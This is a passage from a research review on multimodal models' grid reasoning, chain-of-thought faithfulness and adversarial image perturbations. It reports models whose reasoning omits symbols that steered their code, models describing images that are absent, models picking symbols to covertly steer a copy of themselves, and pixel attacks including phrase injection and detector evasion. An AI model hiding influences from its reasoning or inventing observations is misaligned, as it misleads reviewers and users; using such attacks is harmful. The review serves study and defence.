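These gaps are far smaller than those in ConceptARC, but the image prompt also included an instruction to think of an analogy. The paper describes this condition as adding visual inputs, so the models may have received the digits as well. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.2 reads grids equally well in both forms.

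Other tests still show an advantage for text. *TwinICL*, a September 2026 study of learning from examples, gave six models the same tasks as text and as images, and found an average gap of 20 percentage points in favour of text when the models had 16 examples. One reason for such gaps is that models confuse neighbouring cells. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that models given a picture of a 20 by 20 grid often couldn't reliably identify the colour at a particular position.

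Images help with some puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle whose rule is to magnify a small region. Seven of ten attempts that worked from images solved it, as did one of eight that worked from text and none of eleven that wrote code. In another puzzle, which involves following a boundary, only attempts that wrote code succeeded.

Results also depend on what the software around a model does with the grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays small grid-based games without instructions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared ways of presenting the opening screens of two of these games. Raw grids of characters with tables of their parts scored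 3 of 28 points for understanding the scene, while a picture with a short written list of how the objects relate scored 25. In the second format, however, the software had already picked out the objects, which is a large part of understanding an image.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that the gap between people and models on such puzzles is mainly due to perception. In one test, they showed GPT-4o two groups of line drawings and asked which group a new drawing belonged to. Of the 38 errors they analysed, they attributed 32 to misperception and 6 to reasoning. When GPT-4o first described each drawing separately, it made only 27 errors, but 14 of those were reasoning errors. They attributed each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so a misread drawing can hide a reasoning failure that would have followed anyway.

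### Using a rule more than once

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models on five other tasks using the rules in 400 public ARC puzzles. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

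GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the ordinary answers right, but passed all five of the other tests on only 38% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time.

The models also made mistakes on puzzles for which they had written a correct program. In 79% of these cases, the wrong answer contradicted the model's own program, so the rule in the program doesn't explain most of the mistakes. But each test was a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again and may have found a different one. There is also no human score for the five uses. Still, the result is a reason for caution about o3's 40.0% on images, because a model that states the right rule once may not apply it reliably.

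Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more simply, by giving ten test grids for every rule. They generated and manually reviewed 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and presented them as text to open models. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average, 63.5%. It did best on puzzles about the centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and judging whether things are the same or different (36%).

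Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of tasks, so it evidently mastered some of the rules. In the other 70% of tasks, it got some grids right and others wrong. Unintended rules that work only on some grids would produce this pattern, but so would slips in writing out long grids. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so their results don't separate the two causes.

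An experiment with a much smaller model suggests that three examples are consistent with too many possible rules. VARC, the model from *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), treats each grid as a picture and turns it into another picture. It got all ten test grids right in 2% of tasks when trained on three examples per task, and in 58% when trained on 24. But VARC learns these particular tasks during training, so its results are weak evidence of how a general multimodal model would handle a new puzzle.

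### What models treat as similar

Unintended rules might suggest that models treat each puzzle as an unrelated pattern of cells. Mondorf and colleagues looked inside the models and found otherwise. They recorded the list of numbers, h, that a model had computed by the end of the third example. They then took a task i, a second task j that required the same action (such as recolouring, removing or moving objects), and a third task k that required a different one. Their measure is the probability that the two tasks with the same action are closer together:

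P[d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ)], where d(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

The early layers of Qwen3.5-27B grouped tasks mainly by grid layout. In later layers, grouping by action rose to 73.4%, where 50% means no grouping. Grouping by ConceptARC's concepts was weaker, at 64.5% in the same layer. When the researchers compared tasks whose grids looked similar, grouping by action fell only to 71.6%, so visual resemblance explains little of it.

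This is good evidence that the models form some abstractions that apply across puzzles. Two tasks that both move objects can be close together even if one is about "inside and outside" and the other about "above and below". But a model can represent the right action and still apply it to the wrong objects, as Gemini did when it removed two objects but chose them by size. Grouping by which objects the rule applies to was the weakest of the four kinds the researchers measured, at 57.7%.

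Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping is only a correlation. They didn't alter the representations to see whether the answers changed, so the models may not use these groups to solve the puzzles. The language models also received the exact colour and position of every cell as text, so it is an open question whether they would form the same groups from pictures, where they would first have to find the cells.

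## Whether written reasoning shows what in the image moved the model

A model's written rule for a grid puzzle may not be the one it used. Its chain of thought may also not reflect how it reached an answer, which matters more for safety because developers and users check models partly by reading their reasoning. If something in an image can change a model's answer without appearing in the text, a reviewer who reads only the text can't catch it.

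Written reasoning can mislead a reviewer in three ways. The model can leave out something in the image that changed its answer. It can describe something that isn't in the image. It can also look at the image once and then work from its own text, even while writing that it is checking the image again.

### Symbols that change how a model writes code

*A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Stanford, found that a picture of a red heart can make a model write a different program. In the main task, the model wrote code to list the contents of a binary tree, a branching data structure, in a set order. A programmer can do this by recursion, with a function that calls itself on each branch, or by iteration, with a loop. Both are correct, so testing the finished code would not reveal a switch from one method to the other.

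Each prompt opened with one simple coloured shape on a white background. It told the model to look at the picture, choose recursion or iteration, and write the function. There were 288 symbols (24 shapes in 12 colours), and each model wrote 20 solutions per symbol. The researchers measured a symbol's steering effect as the change in the share of recursive solutions:

ΔP = P(recursion | image) − P(recursion)

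Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always used a loop, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used recursion 40% of the time. With a red heart, Claude and GPT-5.4 used recursion every time. A yellow tick raised Gemini's share to 90%. Triangles and hearts had the largest effects on Claude, averaging 0.83 and 0.79 across all colours. A branching arrow, which looks like a diagram of recursion, did not make Claude more likely to use recursion.

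Control experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Pictures of random noise and photographs of animals had no effect on Claude or GPT-5.4 and slightly lowered Gemini's share of recursion, so the switch did not come from the prompt's wording or from adding any picture at all. The researchers also replaced each symbol with a caption such as "an image of a pink heart", repeated until it took up about as many tokens as the picture. The captions' effects correlated weakly at best with the pictures' effects (−0.05 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Gemini). Shuffling the pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the shape, sharply reduced the effect on Claude and Gemini, and rotating the shapes weakened it in most cases.

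The result is less strange than it sounds, because the main prompt invites the model to use the picture. A person asked to look at a heart and choose a method might also take the heart as a hint. When the researchers removed the word "choose", the effect nearly vanished in Claude and GPT-5.4, but not in Gemini.

They also inserted symbols without mentioning them in the prompt. The strongest symbols still raised the share of recursion by 1.00 for Claude, 0.60 for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5.4, but most of them were different from the strongest symbols in the earlier test. This prompt told the model to follow its personal preference, so the result doesn't show that a heart symbol could override a good reason to use a loop.

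### What the models said about the symbols

Tartaglini and colleagues asked the models directly whether each symbol suggested recursion or iteration. The answers only weakly predicted the symbols' effects, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.31. Claude answered that a plain triangle suggested iteration because it had no smaller triangles inside it, yet the same triangle made Claude use recursion every time.

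The researchers then searched the models' reasoning for remarks that treated the symbol as relevant or dismissed it. Claude returned no reasoning. For the other two models, they counted a symbol as having an effect if it changed the share of recursive solutions by at least 10 percentage points:

| What the reasoning did | Symbol had an effect | Symbol had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the symbol as relevant | 25.0% | 19.3% |
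| Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed it | 71.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention it | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 treated the symbol as relevant | 50.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 dismissed it | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 didn't mention it | 32.7% | 9.6% |

Gemini dismissed the symbol about as often when it had an effect as when it had none. GPT-5.4 credited the symbol more often when its measured effect was zero than when it was not.

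Both results need some correction. With a 40% baseline and only 20 solutions per symbol, about half of all symbols with no real effect on Gemini would pass the 10-point threshold by chance, so some of its dismissals were correct. But nearly three quarters of the traces involved symbols over the threshold, more than chance would produce, so Gemini must also have dismissed many symbols that did influence it. GPT-5.4 already used a loop every time, so if it took a symbol as a hint to use one and followed it, the measured effect would still be zero and its reasoning would wrongly count as unfaithful.

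The unannounced symbols give clearer evidence. GPT-5.4's reasoning never mentioned them, even when they changed its code. Between a third and a half of the relevant Gemini traces also left them out, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. The traces came through the companies' public interfaces, which have usually supplied summaries of the reasoning, so the summaries may have omitted some mentions.

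Looking at the picture would not have helped a reviewer much either. In a small study, seven people guessed which way the strongest symbols steered the models, and only about 36% of their guesses were right, below the 50% expected by chance. Most guesses linked hearts with iteration.

In another experiment, a model had to pick symbols that would steer a second copy of itself. Claude tended to begin with spirals, infinity signs and arrows. Many of the symbols that models first chose failed to steer the copy, so the models revised them by trial and error. People correctly read 66.7% of the failed first attempts but 44.4% of the final, successful symbols. These figures are rough because only three people judged the symbols. The models' free drawings of concepts and stories stayed easy for people to read.

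Tartaglini and colleagues think models are unlikely to use such symbols as a secret code for now, because models are poor at identifying which symbols affect them. The researchers are more concerned that symbols could accidentally influence agents that work from screenshots, where icons and coloured shapes are common. Nobody has yet measured the effect in that setting.

### Mentioning a cue and following it anyway

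A reviewer can't safely assume that a model has noticed the problem just because its explanation mentions a misleading cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 scenes of coloured polygons about which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered a question correctly, and added marks pointing to a wrong option. The model then chose that option in 44 scenes. In 40 of these, its explanation didn't mention the marks, and in the other four it mentioned them but the model still chose the wrong option.

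When they added a misleading text hint as well, the model chose the wrong option in 49 scenes, but only six explanations left out both cues. A reviewer who counted only those six would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was making more mistakes. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned the text but not the marks. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) had similarly found that models rarely mention subtle biases in images compared with explicit ones in text.

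Asking the model to list its evidence and name any cues made its explanations more open but did not improve its answers. On 40 scenes with both cues, wrong answers that mentioned neither cue fell from six to zero, while the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. A newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes, so susceptibility to such cues varies widely between models.

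### Describing images that are not there

Invented observations are easiest to study when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described visual details, including number plates and signs of disease, over 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in model testing raised the rate to 90% or more for most models.

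Four models also kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks when the images were missing. This figure includes lucky guesses, and one of the benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. But Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck can't explain. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those based on real X-rays, so reading such an explanation can't establish that the model saw an image.

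How often a model invents an answer about a missing image depends heavily on the question. Siddharth Vohra of Carnegie Mellon University left the medical image out of about 11,700 queries to Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The models declined to answer 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis 18%, often apparently guided by the patient's age, sex and race (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). When the images were left out in *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other open models refused none.

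Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model learns by minimising its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right answers. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images:

loss without images − loss with images = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A, given the question Q. If the question almost determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer in those cases.

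Ahmed and colleagues then trained ten open models on such examples. Before training, the models answered questions about 45–88% of invalid images as if the images were valid, and training reduced this to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also led one model to wrongly decline questions about valid images, at rates of about 3.5% to 25% across four training runs.

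Models also invent observations when they do have the right image. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. In October 2026, they asked nine current models whether the part was visible and told them to justify the answer from the image. On the edited photographs, the models correctly said the part was not visible 40 to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for people. The models were almost always right about the unedited photographs.

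The human accuracy figure is inflated because the researchers re-edited photographs that most of the annotators got wrong. But this affected at most 21 of the 452 items, so it can't explain the gap between people and models. Telling the models that a detector had failed to find the part corrected some of their errors, but 44 to 85% remained. This failure is serious for someone using a model to inspect equipment, because the model may justify its answer by describing a safety guard that isn't there.

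### Looking once and working from the text

Models often write that they will check the image again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. After a model had reasoned about one picture, the researchers added a sentence such as "let me check the image again" to its reasoning, replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer, and let the model continue.

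The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, normally answered 88.8% of questions about the replacement pictures correctly, but only 34.1% after a swap. When a user's message asked it to look again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The model could evidently use the new picture, but its own written statement that it would look again had little effect. Models trained for long reasoning did worse than their ordinary versions. In one pair, accuracy fell by 48.3 points for the reasoning version and 17.9 points for the ordinary one.

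Relying on earlier notes could be sensible, because pictures don't normally change while someone is looking at them. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) avoid this objection in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* by leaving the image unchanged. They collected the visual clues that four open models wrote down each time they appeared to look at an image. In 42% of samples, two clues contradicted each other. For example, a model wrote that a beach sign pointed left and later that all the signs pointed right. Later clues were no more accurate than earlier ones. From one look to the next, a clue changed from right to wrong in 4.2% of cases and from wrong to right in 4.0%.

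The models nevertheless tended to follow whichever clue came last. Ma and colleagues took a correct and an incorrect clue from a model's own reasoning and added both to the end in either order. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct clue came last and 20.9% when the incorrect one did. They then added a sentence to say that the clues disagreed, but not which was right. This raised the lower figure to 66.6% and left the higher one almost unchanged at 81.8%.

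This is partly good news for people who read reasoning, because the contradictions are visible in the text. Ma and colleagues built a detector that finds them without seeing the image, and using it to alert the models raised their accuracy by 8.4 points on samples with contradictions. The written clues also influenced the answers. Pictures within the reasoning may have less influence. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* that corrupting the visual material in models' reasoning hardly changed their accuracy.

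Models may also leave some images unused from the start. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that give a model several images. They found that one image or the question alone was enough to settle 24.2% of them. To see how much models relied on one image, they turned the others grey and calculated:

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

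A value near 1 means one image helps about as much as all of them. Across 23 open models, the median was 0.78 on questions the researchers had rejected as too easy to shortcut, and 0.18 on questions that needed several images.

The low value for the second group shows only that the questions were well chosen. The models' mistakes on those questions suggest that they sometimes relied on a single image. For three models, 75 to 85% of the wrong answers matched an answer that the model gave when it could see just one of the images, compared with 46 to 53% for a wrong option picked at random. A fixed preference for certain answers could explain part of the match, but a gap of 17 to 23 points remained after the researchers excluded answers that the models also gave with no images. The researchers didn't examine the written reasoning, so it is unknown whether a reader could have told from it that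 a model was relying on one image.

### How people's explanations compare

People also misreport what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory about what would cause them. Gemini appeared to do much the same when it talked about elegant code after seeing a symbol.

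In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 173 people and five models how much of an object must be a certain colour before one should call it that colour. Both groups then named the colours of partly coloured drawings. GPT-5 mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people, unlike the models, follow their own rules.

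Their data support a weaker conclusion. People who stated their rule first put the threshold at 60% coverage on average, but switched to the colour name at about 33%. For drawings that were about half coloured, people's answers followed their stated rules only about 30% of the time. The researchers attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. But the studies they cite found errors of 10 to 20%, which would explain only part of the gap, and the researchers didn't ask their own participants to estimate coverage. They also report about 80% consistency for people, but they calculated the thresholds for that figure from the participants' answers, so it doesn't show that people followed the rules they had stated.

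People and models still made mistakes for clearly different reasons. People treated objects such as apples the same as abstract shapes, but at matched levels of colouring, the models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their typical colours than for shapes. When a drawing had no colour, four of the five models still named the object's usual colour 15 to 25% of the time, while people and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

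So an incomplete explanation doesn't by itself make a model less trustworthy than a person. A model's omissions are worse than a person's when no human reviewer would suspect the influence left out. A manager who knows that people favour the last option can shuffle the options, but few people would think to remove a heart from a page before asking for code. They are also worse when the influence is repeatable. A symbol that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, and an attacker can try hundreds of symbols with little effort, without writing any instruction in the image.

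A tester can remove or change an image and run the same model again with no memory of the first attempt, which isn't possible with a person. Comparing the model's answers is a better check than reading its reasoning, and it is an easy way to find out whether the model used the image at all. Finding out which detail mattered is harder, because the tester first has to think of the right detail to change.

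## Image changes that people do not notice

Some changes to an image alter a model's answer but are so small that a person comparing the two pictures would see no difference. The hearts and triangles that changed models' code, by contrast, were plainly visible.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, made on purpose, that changes a model's output. Let x be the image, f(x) the output and d the change. Researchers set a limit, e, on how far any one colour value may move, and the attacker looks for a d such that:

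f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where |dᵢ| ≤ e for every colour value i

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124, and every value in the image may change at once. The limit only approximates what people can't see. At 16/255, which some studies use, a careful viewer may notice faint noise in a smooth area such as a clear sky.

The changes have to be chosen to mislead the model, because random changes of the same size do almost nothing. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, tested both kinds on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, at 4/255 of the pixel range. The chosen changes lowered its accuracy on questions about how objects relate to each other from 57.3% to 35.9%, while random noise left it at 57.3%.

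### Why tiny changes can have large effects

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each colour value by a weight and adding up the results. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, always by e. All the small effects then push the score the same way. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score changes by:

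e × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the average weight size is 0.01, changing each value by up to 4/255 can move the score by 0.0157 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6. That is enough to turn a confident "no" (a score of −10, say) into a confident "yes". Random changes of 4/255 up or down mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.06 if all the weights were the same size.

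Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were much larger than 4/255, but people could still read the digits easily.

Modern networks are not linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a network behaves linearly only over short stretches. The path from an original image to its attacked version crosses many of these stretches, and more than a path in a random direction does. This rules out the literal version of the explanation, but its arithmetic may still be roughly right, because a function made of many straight pieces can rise along all of them.

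The linear explanation also leaves open why models give weight to patterns that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these patterns help predict the correct label. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, so it can learn to recognize a cat from a faint texture as readily as from a pair of ears. In their definitions, y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and g(x) measures how strongly a pattern is present in image x. The pattern is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Adversarial perturbations work by changing patterns that are useful but not robust.

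Two experiments support this account:

- **Mislabelled images.** The researchers altered photographs slightly until a standard classifier gave each one a chosen label, usually a wrong one, and then relabelled the photographs to match. To a person, the new training set just looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on this set still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about what the labels mean.
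- **Filtered images.** They built a second training set that kept mainly the patterns used by an attack-resistant classifier. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was also fairly resistant.

The account also explains transfer, where a perturbation made for one model often works on another. Models trained on similar pictures will learn similar patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and cite some that don't rely on useful patterns. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that one cause is the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. They proved that, for a simple artificial dataset, any classifier with even a small error rate must misclassify some inputs close to a typical one. It is unclear how far this applies to photographs.

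Calling these fragile patterns "meaningless to people" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with meaningful patterns, so they are less strange than they look.

All these studies used image classifiers, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues is relevant to comparing models with people more generally. If it is right, an attacked model draws a sensible conclusion from evidence that people don't perceive, so the difference would begin with perception. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because they can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

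### How far current models are affected

An attacker who has full access to a model's internals can often make it report something that isn't in the image. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered photographs so that each one's visual tokens resembled those of a photograph of something else. They used 469 pairs of photographs and the open model Qwen3-VL. In separate conversations, they asked the model what the main object was, whether the false object was present, and whether the real one was. They counted a full replacement only if the model named the false object, said it was present, and said the real one was not.

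| Largest change to a colour value | Model confirmed the false object | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The older Qwen2.5-VL gave similar results. On short video clips, the attack fully replaced the content 35.9% of the time when each colour value changed by at most one step (1/255). The clips and photographs came from different collections, which may partly explain the difference in results.

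Zhang and colleagues measured how little change such an attack needs, not how often it would work in practice. They didn't test whether the altered images fool other models or survive the compression that many websites apply. Another AI model scored the answers, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human judgement.

Making a model misdescribe an image is much easier than making it give a particular wrong description. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models with changes of up to 5% of the colour range (about 13/255). Attacks meant to cause any wrong description succeeded 93% to 99.8% of the time. Attacks meant to make the description match a second, randomly chosen photograph succeeded from 2% of the time for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. In one case, Granite-Vision described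 a military tank as an ambulance. A small language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so some of the descriptions counted as wrong may have been harmless rewordings.

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) focuses on this difference between changing a model's answer and controlling what it says. The study tried to make four small open models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in replies to ordinary questions. With pixel values changed by at most 16/255, the attack noticeably changed the wording of the reply in 66.4% of 6,615 cases. Content related to the chosen phrase appeared in only 50 cases (0.756%), and the exact phrase in two (0.030%). Both exact matches were web addresses. In one of them, the model described a screenshot of computer code as a web browser and included the attacker's address. When the chosen phrase was an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, neither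 the phrase nor related content appeared in any reply.

The average is 66.4% because one of the four models, BLIP-2, accounts for a third of the cases and its replies never changed. The other three models' replies changed more than 99% of the time. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture and then compresses it into 32 tokens, which may discard the perturbation, but Liu and Lao didn't test this explanation.

The two attacks had different aims, so the rate of 0.030% is less reassuring than it looks beside Zhang and colleagues' 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues tailored each change to one picture and one model, and wanted the model only to report a different object. Liu and Lao wanted exact words whatever the user asked, and they added their perturbation to the photographs with a general-purpose tool that loses much of the detail. A more tailored attack could well do better. For now, someone who wants a model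 to repeat a particular phrase would probably have more success writing it in the image.

Evidence on closed models, whose internals are secret, is older and mixed. An attacker has to build the image on open models and hope that it also fools the closed one. Liu and Lao uploaded one of their two successful images to GPT-4o, which remarked on the distortion and read the code correctly. They tried this only once and kept no record of it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 200 images made for Google's Bard and GPT-4V fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 46% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. None of these studies tested the leading closed models of late 2026.

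### Whether better reasoning would catch the change

If these attacks damaged reasoning, accuracy should fall most on questions that need more reasoning. Banerjee and Saifuddin found some support for this. At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on questions about single objects and 21 on questions about relations. Gemma 4's fell by 8 points on single objects and 16 on relations. The gap for LLaVA-1.5 remained when they used only images with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

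However, the researchers chose the changes to distort the vision encoder's output, without reference to any question, so both kinds of question faced the same damage. Performance on relations probably fell more because a model needs more of the encoder's output to judge where two things are than to tell whether one of them is there. The pattern also reversed in some tests. On chest X-rays, Gemma 4 lost 60 points on whether something was present and 52 on where it was.

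Changing the encoder makes a large difference to how well a model withstands attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with an ordinary encoder and a hardened one trained on attacked images. The models' scores measure how closely their captions match captions written by people. At 4/255, the score fell from 121 to 13 with the ordinary encoder and from 109 to 67 with the hardened one. The hardened encoder did slightly worse on unaltered images.

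McDonald and colleagues tested directly whether reasoning helps. They gave three related models the 200 images made for Bard and GPT-4V, along with the unaltered originals, and asked them to pick the right label from 30. The models answered either at once or after a chain of thought. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original, direct | Original, with reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, with reasoning |
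|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (not hardened) | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA (lightly hardened) | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA (heavily hardened) | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on attacked images only if the model already has some resistance to attacks. On their account, a model can't reach the right answer by reasoning about an image unlike anything in its training, but hardening the model makes attacked images familiar enough to reason about.

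The table supports a weaker conclusion. Reasoning raised LLaVA-1.5's score on altered images by 6.5 points, which didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, and FARE-LLaVA's by 9.5 points, which did. The difference between those gains is six images out of 200. The table shows more clearly that reasoning did not make up for the effect of the alterations, since LLaVA-1.5 with reasoning still did much worse on altered images than it had done on the originals without reasoning.

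Larger models and longer reasoning produce similar results. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on the altered images rose only from 13% to 18%, on a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Attacks on o1 still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, improved significantly with thousands of tokens of reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues had hardened its encoder. For a picture of a weevil, the hardened version's reasoning contained 28 references to the insect's characteristic snout. The ordinary version's reasoning contained four and described the snout as absent, and its answer was wrong.

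Zhang and colleagues found that when an attacked picture made no sense, Qwen3-VL tended to merge the conflicting signals into one story rather than point out the conflict. They altered a film clip so that it would look to the model like a video of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but kept the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the film. Asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video. The encoder supplied the false evidence here, but the language model made it more convincing by fitting the contradictory details into a coherent description.

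A second look can help if it brings in new evidence. *ORCA* (2025) describes a system that questions a multimodal model repeatedly and checks its answers against several small vision models. Its designers built it to reduce ordinary mistakes about objects, but it also became more resistant to attacks. They credit the variety of models, which makes sense because a perturbation that fools one encoder may not fool another. Looking again with the same encoder is less promising. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that models that use visual material in their chain of thought are more accurate but more sensitive to altered images. As with ORCA, adding a separate object-detection model improved resistance.

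So these are mainly failures of the encoder, and better reasoning alone would leave most of them in place.

### Detecting altered images

Another defence is to screen images before the model answers. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a method that measures how well an image matches each of 70 general descriptions, in categories such as animals, vehicles and food. Attacked images tend to produce odd combinations of matches. The method also shifts or blurs the image slightly and checks whether the matches change. This check was the most useful addition to the basic measurements.

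In one test, the detector caught 92.85% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one image in a thousand were attacked, then out of a million images the detector would catch about 930 of the 1,000 attacked ones and wrongly flag almost 50,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

The detector is also weaker against an attacker who knows about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured the chance that an attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, which would be 50% with random guessing. When they trained and tested the detector on the same kind of attack, the chance was between 91% and nearly 100%. When the attack was also designed to avoid detection, the chance averaged 79% on one set of images and 84% on another. The tests used encoders that match images to short descriptions,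 so they don't show how well the method would protect a model that holds conversations.

### Whether people are affected too

Three studies suggest that people are not entirely immune to these perturbations. In Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 experiment with the doglike cats, people saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second. They made more mistakes when the perturbation was added to the picture upright than when it was added upside down, so a general loss of image quality doesn't explain the effect.

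There are two good reasons not to treat this as the same weakness. People had no time to look again, which is how they normally correct a first impression. The changes were also as large as 32/255, enough for people to notice, and some made the animal look more like a dog. Saying "dog" in response to doglike features is different from the kind of mistake a model makes at 4/255.

In Zhou and Firestone's 2019 experiment, which had no time limit, people tended to choose the same labels as the machines. But many of the images were strange patterns that didn't look like anything in particular, so the result is weak evidence about changes that people can't see. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found that the agreement between people and machines was much weaker than Zhou and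 Firestone had reported, and depended on which images and answer options the researchers chose. For some kinds of adversarial image, they found no agreement.

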